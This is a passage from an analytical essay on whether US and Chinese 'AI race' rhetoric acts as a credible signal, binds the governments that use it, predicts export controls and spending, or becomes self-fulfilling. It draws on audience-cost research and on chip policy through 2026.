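Even so, the historical cases are a good reason not to assume that a government will ignore a statement because its analysts do. Suppose that a leader and the leader's intelligence chief both start with a 0.3 probability that a rival is hostile. A minister from the rival country then insults the leader on television. The intelligence chief thinks a hostile government is only 1.2 times as likely as a mild one to make such a remark, and raises the estimate to 0.34. The leader takes the insult personally, treats it as four times as likely to come from a hostile government as from a mild one,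 and raises the estimate to 0.63.

The rival then increases its spending on military computing. The chief thinks a hostile government is five times as likely to do this as one that isn't hostile, and raises the estimated probability of hostility to 0.72. The leader, who has little interest in budget tables, considers it only 1.2 times as likely and moves to 0.67. The two now nearly agree, but for different reasons. An apology might reassure the leader but would barely affect the chief, while cutting the programme might reassure the chief but would barely affect the leader. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why softer language could matter in one part of a government and be useless in another.

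Most race rhetoric is poorly suited to moving a leader in this way. A long essay about superintelligence or a plan with 90 recommendations is abstract and not about the foreign leader personally. A leader who already distrusts the United States may learn little from one more speech about winning. Personal insults, broken private promises and friendly gestures at a summit are more like the evidence that moved Carter, Chamberlain and Reagan.

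In the Cold War cases, American leaders did not use the joint intelligence estimates to decide what Moscow intended, so a careful report dismissing an insult might have made little difference. But a leader's reaction also has to become policy, and agencies and ministries write the lists, licences and budget proposals that leaders approve. They can therefore use a leader's anger much as Chinese planners could use Lutnick's remark.

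## When public race rhetoric binds the government that uses it

Race rhetoric can affect the government that uses it as well as the one that hears it. A president who has told voters that the United States must beat China in AI may find it awkward to sell China the chips it wants. How much the statement constrains the president depends on its wording and on who would punish the president for backing down.

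### Fearon's argument

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition that the public can watch. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation continues. An irresolute leader has good reason to back down early, so each side learns about its rival's resolve from how long the rival holds out.

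The growing political penalty for giving way can also change what a leader prefers to do. Suppose a leader values going to war at −10 and giving way quietly at 0. A rival who knows this will treat any threat as a bluff. But if giving way after a public threat would mean lost support equivalent to 12, the leader would prefer war, and the threat becomes believable. Both leaders may commit themselves this way before either has learned enough about the other, and then both would rather fight than give way.

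Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and expected this to favour democracies. For this to work, the leader must make a commitment specific enough to break, and the audience must notice if the leader breaks it and be willing and able to punish them. The rival government must also understand all this, or the leader risks punishment without gaining credibility.

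### What voters and politicians told Tomz

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters would impose such a cost. The cost is hard to observe in historical records because leaders who expect punishment avoid making empty threats. Tomz therefore ran an experiment in which 1,127 American adults read about a country invading its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. In both versions the invader won.

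*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) reports that 49% of respondents disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, and 33% disapproved of the one who stayed out. The audience cost is the difference, 16 percentage points, give or take about six. The audience cost was higher when the president had escalated further before backing down.

Politicians seem to expect this reaction. In 2006 Tomz and three students put almost the same story to 47 British members of parliament. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. The sample was small, so the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points. The politicians were less sure that democracies had an advantage. When asked who was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% chose a democratic leader and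 32% a dictator. Some pointed out that dictators depend on looking strong and have nobody to share the blame with.

It is less clear why voters object. One theory is that they want to protect their country's reputation, but the experiment in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) casts doubt on it. American respondents also gave lower ratings to foreign leaders who backed down, even though this did no harm to America's reputation.

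### Doubts from real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in the crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit them, because they wanted to keep their options open. Those who backed down could say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a larger defence budget was their response. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

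They also question cases that seem to support the theory. In 1898 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising letters to France during a dispute over Fashoda, on the Nile. Publishing them seemed to commit him to that position, but the public was already furious with France and ministers were already pressing him to stand firm. Giving way would have hurt him politically even if he had published nothing.

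The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises that ended without war. According to *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes, he argued that the audience-cost mechanism requires the adversary to understand that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down. He found that opponents ignored such commitments and that other factors explained the outcomes better. Slantchev replied that part of this criticism does not apply to the theory, which does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. Fearon's 1994 article did predict an advantage for democracies, however, so Slantchev's reading of it is generous.

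The experiments and the histories are compatible. People in Tomz's experiment judged an empty threat they had just read about, whereas real voters may never hear of one, or may hear the president's excuse at the same time. Snyder and Borghard cite another American experiment in which the audience cost shrank dramatically once the president could point to new information. So audience costs probably exist, but a leader who chooses words carefully can usually avoid them.

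### Audiences in China

China's leaders do not face national elections, but powerful insiders can still remove an authoritarian leader. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) argues that this threat helps a leader show resolve when insiders can coordinate without the leader finding out, when they think worse of a leader who backs down, and when foreigners can see that removal is possible. Soviet officials could remove Khrushchev in 1964 because he did not control the secret police, and nearly all of them kept their jobs afterwards. In Weeks's statistics on military disputes, democracies were no better at showing resolve than most authoritarian governments. The main exceptions were regimes built around one person who controls the security services and appointments.

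China was a standard example of collective party rule when Weeks wrote. It fits that category less well now, since it abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022. If his colleagues can no longer coordinate against him, his public promises bind him less than his predecessors' promises bound them.

Ordinary citizens may still matter, because the Party worries about unrest. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) repeated Tomz's design with 3,261 Chinese adults in 2014. Disapproval was 12 points higher after an empty verbal threat than after staying out, not far below the American figure. However, the difference was 5.6 points in one round of the survey and 14 in the other, and the respondents were internet users who tended to be younger, better educated and more urban than other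 Chinese people.

The wording of a threat also affects how citizens judge a government that doesn't follow through. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China, one using an invented dispute and the other reminding people of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't act on. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising future success.

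This fits Beijing's response to the American remote-access rule of November 2026. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but named no measure and no date. A threat that vague can please a domestic audience without committing the government to act, so it gives Washington little evidence of what China will do.

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, studied how Chinese leaders could back out of a confrontation. Their 2015 survey experiment described a conflict between China and Japan and gave respondents different reasons for a Chinese concession. Compared with an unexplained concession, approval was higher when the leader turned to economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, said war would harm China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. Approval was lower when the leader gave in to American military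 threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

People may care much less about chips than about islands. But if the pattern holds for chips too, American officials who boast that their controls are forcing China to yield make it harder for Chinese leaders to compromise. A more recent survey of 2,506 adults in mainland China points the same way. According to its report, as quoted in The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026), the public was "ready to deal but not back down" over trade and keen for China to be treated as an equal.

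An authoritarian government can also create audience costs deliberately. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that allowing anti-foreign protests is a costly signal, because protests can turn against the government and are hard to suppress. Foreigners do not always read such signals as Beijing would like. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, respondents in Vietnam took street protests in China seriously but tended to regard online anger as a bluff.

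In Chubb's survey of foreign policy experts, *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, American, British and Australian analysts raised their estimates of China's resolve after reading about Chinese public opinion. But Chinese publicity was more likely to make them approve a military response than to make them cautious. Rhetoric that binds its speaker may therefore be more provocative than rhetoric that everyone discounts.

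### Slogans, targets and laws

Most of this research concerns threats of war, where backing down is fairly easy to recognise. A promise to win the AI race is much harder to break, because it specifies no action, deadline or criterion for winning. More specific commitments differ in who can enforce them.

| Commitment | What would count as backing down | Who could punish it | Likely way out |
|---|---|---|---|
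| "We will win the AI race" | Nothing in particular | Voters, if they noticed | Describing almost any policy as a way to win |
| Dated spending pledge | Missing the sum or the date | Investors, partners, political opponents | Delaying, or counting old spending as new |
| Target in a Chinese plan | Missing the figure | Senior Party officials | Redefining the figure or no longer mentioning it |
| Export regulation | Withdrawing it or granting many licences | Legislators | Rewriting it without a vote |
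| Statute | Ignoring or repealing it | Courts and legislators | Using waivers, or persuading legislators to amend it |

Spending pledges are weaker commitments than they look. Quek points out that a promise of future payments creates its own commitment problem, since the sender may stop paying, and so it may need a separate mechanism for tying hands, such as a contract. Stargate's partners announced that they intended to invest $500 billion, but the announcement did not bind them to do so. OpenAI's leases and Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus are binding because another company can sue over them.

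Chinese plan targets have dates and figures, and officials whose careers depend on meeting them have reason to take them seriously. But the government that sets a target usually also measures the result. For example, officials reported that China's AI industry had far exceeded its 2025 target, but outsiders could not easily tell what they had counted. The government can also stop mentioning a plan while continuing the policy. After Made in China 2025 became a focus of American complaints in 2018, Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning it in public, though the government went on supporting the industries it covered.

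### The price of selling chips to China

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China is a good test of whether race rhetoric had constrained him. Less than five months earlier, his administration had published *Winning the Race*, which called for global dominance in AI. The H200 was much more powerful than the H20, which the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell again that summer.

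The promise to win the AI race was compatible with selling H20 chips to China. Lutnick argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which made them part of winning. Opponents thought the way to win was to deny China the chips, and the wording of the promise gave no basis for deciding which side had kept it.

Members of both parties objected. Democrats on the House Select Committee on China had criticised the H20 reversal, and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, demanded strict conditions on H200 sales. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked Nvidia's influence over the policy. But Moolenaar and Warren had wanted tighter controls since early 2025, well before *Winning the Race* was published. They resembled the British public in the Fashoda crisis, who would have opposed a concession whatever their leader had said.

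Congress did little to stop the sales at first. In 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped the provision that December, as Trump was approving H200 sales.

Legislators tried again in 2026. In July they moved three export-control measures into the following year's defence bill, which Chow (2026) describes as a new escalation in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. AI was among the main China-related subjects in both chambers' proposals, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures. By mid-October the full House and the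 Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval the measures needed, agreed to include them in the final package. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the most important measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the ban has a good chance of becoming law.

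But the ban would not cover the H200, and Washington could keep allowing those sales case by case. Congress was therefore close to preventing a further concession, a year after the first, without reversing the one Trump had made. The ban would reduce presidential discretion, but it is poor evidence of an audience cost in Fearon's sense, because the bill's supporters objected to the policy itself and would have had the same reason to act if Trump had never mentioned a race.

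There is no sign that voters punished Trump for the sales either. No known published poll has measured how the chip decisions affected his support, and his overall approval rating cannot show the effect because it also reflects prices, wars and other news. Responsible Statecraft, an outlet that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, describes Americans as becoming friendlier towards China and more sceptical of warnings about it. If so, many voters may not have objected to the sales.

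The effect could also have been too small for a poll to detect. Suppose one voter in 20 saw the H200 decision as a broken promise, and disapproval among those voters rose by 16 points, as it did among Tomz's respondents. Overall disapproval would then rise by only 0.8 of a point, well within the usual margin of error. Few voters follow export licensing, and because Beijing kept most of the H200s out of mainland China, American critics had little to show them.

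A better test would copy Tomz's method. Researchers could tell every respondent that a president had allowed sales of advanced chips to China, and tell one group that the president had earlier promised to win the AI race. Any extra disapproval in that group, compared with a group told of no promise, would be the audience cost of the slogan. A third group could read about a promise never to sell those chips, which would show how much specific wording matters.

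Even an attentive public might not have restrained Trump. The Constitution bars him from being elected president again, and Snyder and Borghard note that a leader who is leaving office may not care about punishment. His party's legislators still have to face voters, which may help explain why the more durable restrictions came from Congress.

### Laws, contracts and people with something to lose

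Race rhetoric may bind a government more effectively by helping to create obligations that outlast the speech. A legislator who wants a chip ban can quote the president's own promise to win, and the ban, once enacted, stays in force even if the promise is forgotten. Executive restrictions are easier to reverse. The Trump administration imposed and lifted the H20 restriction within about three months, and withdrew Biden's diffusion rule four months after its publication, all without needing a vote in Congress. To undo a statutory ban early, a president would need new legislation or a waiver in the original law.

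Spending on AI and chips creates groups that would lose if policy changed. The companies building American data centres have signed leases and borrowed money, and would suffer if the government lost interest in AI. In China, Huawei, SMIC and the investors in the state chip fund would lose business if Beijing let Nvidia sell freely there again. These groups would have reason to resist such changes even if both governments stopped talking about a race.

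These groups do not all want confrontation. Nvidia has gained enormously from the American build-out, yet it lobbied against the chip measures because it also wants Chinese customers. Alibaba and ByteDance have benefited from China's enthusiasm for AI and would like to buy more American chips. Race rhetoric is also at most partly responsible for these interests. Many would have formed without it, since AI was profitable and chipmakers wanted subsidies anyway.

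Beijing denounced the American chip measures in July 2026, when they were only proposals in a bill, so Chinese officials were watching Congress as well as Trump. At the time, Trump could still offer Blackwell chips for rare earths, as he had offered H20s. If the ban becomes law, China will have more reason to believe an American refusal to sell, and both presidents will have one fewer concession to trade.

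## How well race rhetoric predicts costly policy

A slogan that does not bind the government using it can still warn a rival, if governments tend to use such slogans shortly before they act. Race rhetoric would then be a leading indicator, meaning that it predicts later action without necessarily causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it.

A speech can come before a policy because it persuades legislators to fund it, or because the speaker already knows of a plan and is preparing the public for it. The difference often doesn't matter to a rival deciding whether to prepare. Suppose a Chinese company would lose $100 million if a new rule cut off its chips, and buying them early would cost an extra $50 million in interest, storage and obsolete stock. It should buy early if it thinks the rule is more than 50% likely, whether the speech helped cause the rule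 or only revealed it. The difference matters more if the speeches stop. If they only reveal plans, the US government would impose the same controls without them, and rivals would have less warning.

### Twelve statements and what followed

In the table, a "hit" means that the government did roughly what a reader of the statement would have expected.

| Statement | Speaker's power over the policy | What followed | Interval | Result |
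|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China 2025: 70% of core components from domestic suppliers by 2025 | High | Large state investment, but most chips still foreign | 10 years | Right direction, missed figure |
| China's 2017 plan: a core AI industry of 400 billion yuan by 2025 | High | Officials reported over 1.2 trillion | 8 years | Hit, by officials' own count |
| National Security Commission on AI, final report, March 2021 | Advice only | Controls on chipmaking equipment, but far less research money than it wanted | 19 months to the controls | Mixed |
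| Sullivan: "as large of a lead as possible", September 2022 | High | Chip rule | 3 weeks | Hit |
| Sullivan: "small yard", April 2023 | High | Wider chip rule | 6 months | Miss, if taken as a promise of restraint |
| Aschenbrenner: the government will end up running the AGI effort, June 2024 | None | No such project by December 2026 | 30 months so far | Open |
| Congressional commission: a Manhattan Project for AGI, November 2024 | Advice only | Genesis Mission, a platform for using AI in science | 12 months | Mostly a miss |
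| Xi: self-reliance in AI chips, April 2025 | Highest | Regulators steered companies away from the H20 | 3 months | Hit |
| House of Representatives: ten-year ban on state AI laws, May 2025 | Shared with the Senate | Congress dropped it; Trump later ordered a campaign against state laws | 7 months to the order | Miss, then a weaker substitute |
| *Winning the Race*, July 2025 | High, except over funding | Some action on 61 of 103 recommendations | 13 months | Mixed |
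| Amodei: restrict remote access to chips, September 2026 | None | Remote-access rule | 65 days | Hit |
| China's commerce ministry: countermeasures if Washington persists, November 2026 | High | None known by early December | Under 3 weeks so far | Open |

President Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" is missing because no outcome could have counted against it.

Sullivan and Xi had power over the policies they described, and action followed within three months. Action followed Amodei's essay about as quickly, but he had no say over export rules. The House Select Committee on China had recommended the same restriction in April 2025, 19 months before the rule, so anyone who had followed the committee would have learned little from the essay. A speaker's authority is not enough to make rhetoric a reliable predictor either, since Sullivan's "small yard" would have misled anyone who relied on it.

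According to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) said that Congress had put 19 of its recommendations into the defence act of December 2020, three months before the commission's final report came out. The commission also supplied draft legislation that lawmakers could copy. The final report therefore partly described policy already under way.

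The commission's recommendations were a much worse guide to spending. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* called for the government to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That path implied $16 billion in fiscal 2025, but the government spent about $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. Spending had still more than tripled from just under $1 billion in 2020, so the target correctly pointed to growth but was about five times too high. The commission also wanted $8 billion a year for Pentagon AI research by 2025, the American Institute of Physics reported. The Pentagon's whole AI request for 2024 was $1.8 billion.

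American race rhetoric has predicted export rules better than research budgets. A government department can issue an export rule on its own, at little cost to the Treasury, whereas Congress has to approve research funding every year.

China's plans have predicted the direction of its policy well over long periods. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* dates the aim of replacing foreign chipmaking equipment to well before the United States expanded its controls. A reader who took the 2015 targets seriously might have been wrong about every figure but still foreseen that Beijing would one day turn down Nvidia's chips.

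### How far a statement should move an observer

The intervals in the table are less impressive than they look because Washington tightened its controls so often. After the October 2022 rule, it took five more major steps against Chinese technology companies: the updated chip rule of October 2023, the rule of December 2024, the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, the affiliates rule of September 2025 and the remote-access rule of November 2026. A day chosen at random between the first rule and the last had a 7% chance of being followed by a new restriction within three weeks, 30% within three months and 56% within six months. A speech made six months before a restriction was therefore little better than a random date at predicting it. The three-week interval after Sullivan's speech is more striking, particularly because broad restrictions were rarer before 2022.

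The three-month figure can serve as a starting point for the earlier method of revising probabilities. American politicians talk about winning the AI race almost constantly, so suppose that they do so in 95% of the three-month periods before a new restriction and in 90% of the others. Hearing the slogan would raise the estimate from 0.30 only to 0.31. Now suppose that a senior official with power over export policy announces a new doctrine, as Sullivan did, in half of the periods before a restriction and in 10% of the others. The estimate would rise to

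(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

The company deciding whether to buy chips early should ignore the slogan and act on the doctrine. The 0.30 is the only figure taken from the record, which contains too little evidence to estimate the others.

A list of famous statements is also a biased record. People remember Sullivan's speech because the chip rule came three weeks later, and have forgotten many similar speeches that were not followed by any policy. The list therefore makes rhetoric look more predictive than it is. It also leaves out policies that nobody announced in advance.

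One way to reduce the bias is to check everything in a single document. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) did this for all 103 recommendations in *Winning the Race*, as of 27 August 2026.

| Status after 13 months | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

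A recommendation picked at random would probably have led to some action but not been completed. "Completed" here means only that there was an administrative output, such as a published document. The export programme had attracted 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly chosen any priority packages. The audit found no finished data centre attributable to the plan. Some of the progress would have happened without it, since the Department of Energy had identified 16 possible data centre sites on federal land three months before the plan came out.

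Governments can adopt more of the advice they receive when they have more time. Ma and Montgomery reported in 2024 that the government had implemented, or nearly implemented, about 80% of the 82 recommendations made in March 2020 by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body on cyber defence. Montgomery had been the commission's executive director, and the scoring was generous because "nearing implementation" can include a proposal in a bill with a clear path to approval, according to FDD (2025), the think tank that publishes the assessments.

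Reading a whole policy document does not reveal what it left out. *Winning the Race* proposed spreading American AI around the world, but in June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to one of Anthropic's models after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) reports that by July the White House's approach to security had "veered" from the plan. The plan was also a poor guide to chip sales. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's new priority as exporting the "American AI technology stack". A reader expecting a blockade would not have predicted that.

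### The companies that sold the race

Much race rhetoric comes from people who want something from their own government. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to seek military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. One co-author set out the main evidence in Transformer, which another co-author edits.

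The best example involving contracts is Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

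The market such companies were addressing grew quickly. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counts 254 Pentagon AI contracts in 2022, 657 in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026. Their potential value rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2024, although the Pentagon can end up paying far less than a contract's potential value.

The evidence on export controls is mostly about the people who worked on them. Transformer, citing WIRED, reports that a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the key work on the 2022 controls. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the NSCAI, whose commissioners included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

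The documents are most explicit on regulation. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The tactic predates 2025. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme and connects it to IBM's case for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

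This is good evidence that companies used the argument, but weaker evidence that it worked. Opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument about China, but Congress rejected the ban. *Winning the Race* included faster data centre construction and more government use of AI, both of which OpenAI had requested. But Trump had ordered the plan before OpenAI made its requests, and its stated aim was American dominance, so the company was partly repeating what the White House already believed.

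Companies also had other means of persuasion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes Silicon Valley's return to Pentagon work to money and relationships as well as ideas, and points to the industry's political donations. The study acknowledges that some advocates of the race story sincerely believe it. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded work at CSET and RAND, two of the institutions it lists as influences on Biden's policy.

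Companies also used race rhetoric to support different policies. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia said that America would win by selling its technology to the world. The same rhetoric accompanied the Biden administration's restrictions and the Trump administration's later relaxation of some of them, so it cannot explain why either administration chose its policy.

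Heavy commercial use also makes the phrase less informative to a rival. A company that cites China when asking for looser copyright rules would probably cite it whatever the request. Chinese state media have noticed the commercial motive. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold a WIRED report about a group that spread fear of Chinese AI and was linked to a political fund backed by technology investors. A Chinese official who believes that investors are paying for the alarm has reason to discount it. The specific request may still be worth noting, since a wealthy company with allies in the White House sometimes gets what it asks for.

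### Officials' own reasons

On the opposing view, officials adopted these policies because they themselves were worried about China. He and Heeks's *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* attributes the narrative largely to state actors who treat AI as a security matter. Congress and government agencies chose the NSCAI's members, and its executive director told WIRED that most of the 15 did not come from the technology industry.

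Some of the best evidence for this view comes from private conversations. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters who spoke to senior Biden officials on background. The officials discussed misinformation and job losses, but the reporters came away believing that their overriding aim was to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Anonymous officials gain little with voters by expressing this concern, so it was probably sincere, though they could have absorbed it from the industry.

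The chip controls fit the security explanation best. Allen (2023) describes the October 2022 rule as an attempt to cut off China's access to future military AI, and a reversal of nearly three decades of American trade policy. The rule cost American chip companies sales, which is hard to explain if it was written to benefit the industry, although companies such as Anthropic that buy chips instead of selling them had less to lose. The Cairo Review describes how concern inside government in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI gradually narrowed to concern about China.

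Lobbying probably explains more of the policy on regulation than on military contracts, because the companies making the race argument stood to benefit directly from the regulatory decisions. Its influence on military contracts is harder to judge because the companies and defense officials wanted the same thing. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* quotes Palantir's chief technology officer saying that the West had lost its ability to deter China because of bureaucracy, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, calling weapons buying "unacceptably slow". Either man could have reached his view without the other's influence.

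Cases in which companies and security hawks wanted opposite things are more useful, but their outcomes are mixed. Nvidia lost when Washington restricted its H20 chip in April 2025 and won when Washington relented in July. Internal papers would help more, but they are scarce. A privacy group sued the NSCAI and obtained many of its documents, including the commissioners' ethics forms, but details of the commissioners' disclosures were blacked out.

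## Whether calling AI a race makes it one

Companies often use race rhetoric to get money or lighter rules from their own government, but critics worry more about its effect on other governments. Critics who call it self-fulfilling rarely set out their argument step by step, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Influential Americans describe AI as a contest that one country must win.
2. China's leaders conclude that the United States means to dominate them, or that losing the contest would be disastrous.
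3. They respond by developing AI faster, with less openness and less attention to safety.
4. American officials take this response as proof that the description was right, and speed up in turn.
5. Without the description, the competition would have been milder or safer.

If all five are true, softer language would reduce the danger.

### Three versions of the argument

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. The dangers included cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They wrote that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead, and did not claim that talk had created the competition. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise warned that the "AI arms race"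 narrative gave a mistaken picture of AI's risks and introduced new ones.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, blaming Americans for the story of a race to superintelligence. Transformer relays the warning that this fiction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that AI might plausibly one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. The fiction was that China was already racing for this advantage, which could be false even if such an advantage is possible.

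Rendall and colleagues warn that if the race narrative pushed China into racing, the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or help create an AI that nobody controls.

Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that calling AI a race could make it one. Werner points out that when American laboratories warn Washington about China, Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders came to believe that the loser would be permanently subjugated, they would logically try either to catch up or to stop AI development altogether, perhaps by moving against Taiwan, where factories make many of the world's advanced chips.

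These authors describe three ways in which talk could make a race worse. The rival might react to the talk itself, or to changes the talk causes in the speaker's own policy. The talk might also make later offers of cooperation hard to believe. Costly-signalling theory is a much stronger objection to some of these than to others.

### Reacting to the talk itself

Race rhetoric can provoke China directly only if Chinese officials hear it, believe it and change a budget, law or programme because of it. According to costly-signalling theory, they have little reason to believe it, because governments with mild intentions also talk about winning.

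Werner's evidence does not overcome this objection. The Chinese reactions Werner lists, including export restrictions on gallium and germanium, support for domestic chipmaking tools and the $47.5 billion chip fund, are presented as retaliation for American trade and technology restrictions. They show that China responds to chip controls, but Rendall and colleagues need evidence that it responds to a narrative.

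The theory does not rule out a direct reaction to rhetoric. Lutnick's "addicted" remark may have helped Chinese officials who already wanted to keep Nvidia out of China. Beijing may also treat statements by American companies as statements by their government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes research on AlphaGo which found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of private American firms as an extension of the state's.

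Race rhetoric also includes claims about the technology, and the theory applies less to these. Readers can judge the reasoning behind a claim that superintelligence would decide the balance of power, regardless of what the author risked by publishing it. An essay could therefore persuade Chinese leaders that AI matters more than they had thought, even if they learned nothing from it about American intentions.

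This is the most plausible form of direct provocation, but Rendall and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence of it, which is partly why they doubt that states would go to war to prevent it. Policymakers that sceptical would be unlikely to start a crash programme because of an American essay. They might start one after seeing what new models could do, but they would then be reacting to the models' capabilities rather than to the essay.

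### Changing the speaker's own policy

Race rhetoric can also provoke China without any Chinese official hearing it. Suppose that talk of a race raises the chance of Congress passing a new chip ban from 40% to 50%. Suppose also that China would start a large new programme 60% of the time after a ban and 20% of the time without one. The chance of a Chinese programme then rises from

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

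to

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

The invented figures show why costly-signalling theory does not rule out this route. China is responding to a ban, the kind of costly act that the theory predicts rivals will take seriously.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which Washington takes more aggressive measures to slow Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. The Cairo Review also argues that the American approach to China raises the risk of conflict. Both accounts would hold even if American officials had imposed the controls without talking about a race.

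It is uncertain whether the talk changed the policy at all. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Werner similarly thinks that presenting AI as an existential competition is essentially the only effective way to win bipartisan support for government spending. Werner draws on the idea of securitisation, in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and, if the relevant audience (here, an American one) accepts this, gains permission for measures that would otherwise look extreme.

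But the lobbying record is stronger evidence that companies used the argument than that it worked. Rendall and colleagues also cite the decision to allow H200 sales to China as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently.

Abiri describes a view that states should regulate AI developers as little as possible because beating the rival matters most. If that view leads a government to drop a safety rule, its own AI becomes more dangerous whether or not China or any other country reacts, so costly-signalling theory has no bearing on this danger.

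### Making offers of cooperation harder to believe

A government that has promised to dominate AI may later offer to work with a rival on safety, and its earlier words could make the offer look like a trick. This would happen only if the rival at least partly believed the hostile words and would otherwise have been willing to believe the offer.

Costly-signalling theory casts doubt on both conditions, because an offer is cheap talk too. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington sincerely wants joint safety rules. A sincere government would propose them 90% of the time, and an insincere one would do so 60% of the time, to look responsible or slow China down. The proposal raises the official's estimate to 60%. If the official had first heard a speech about dominance, which an insincere government is 1.5 times as likely to give as a sincere one, the estimate would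 have fallen to 40%, and the proposal would have raised it only to 50%.

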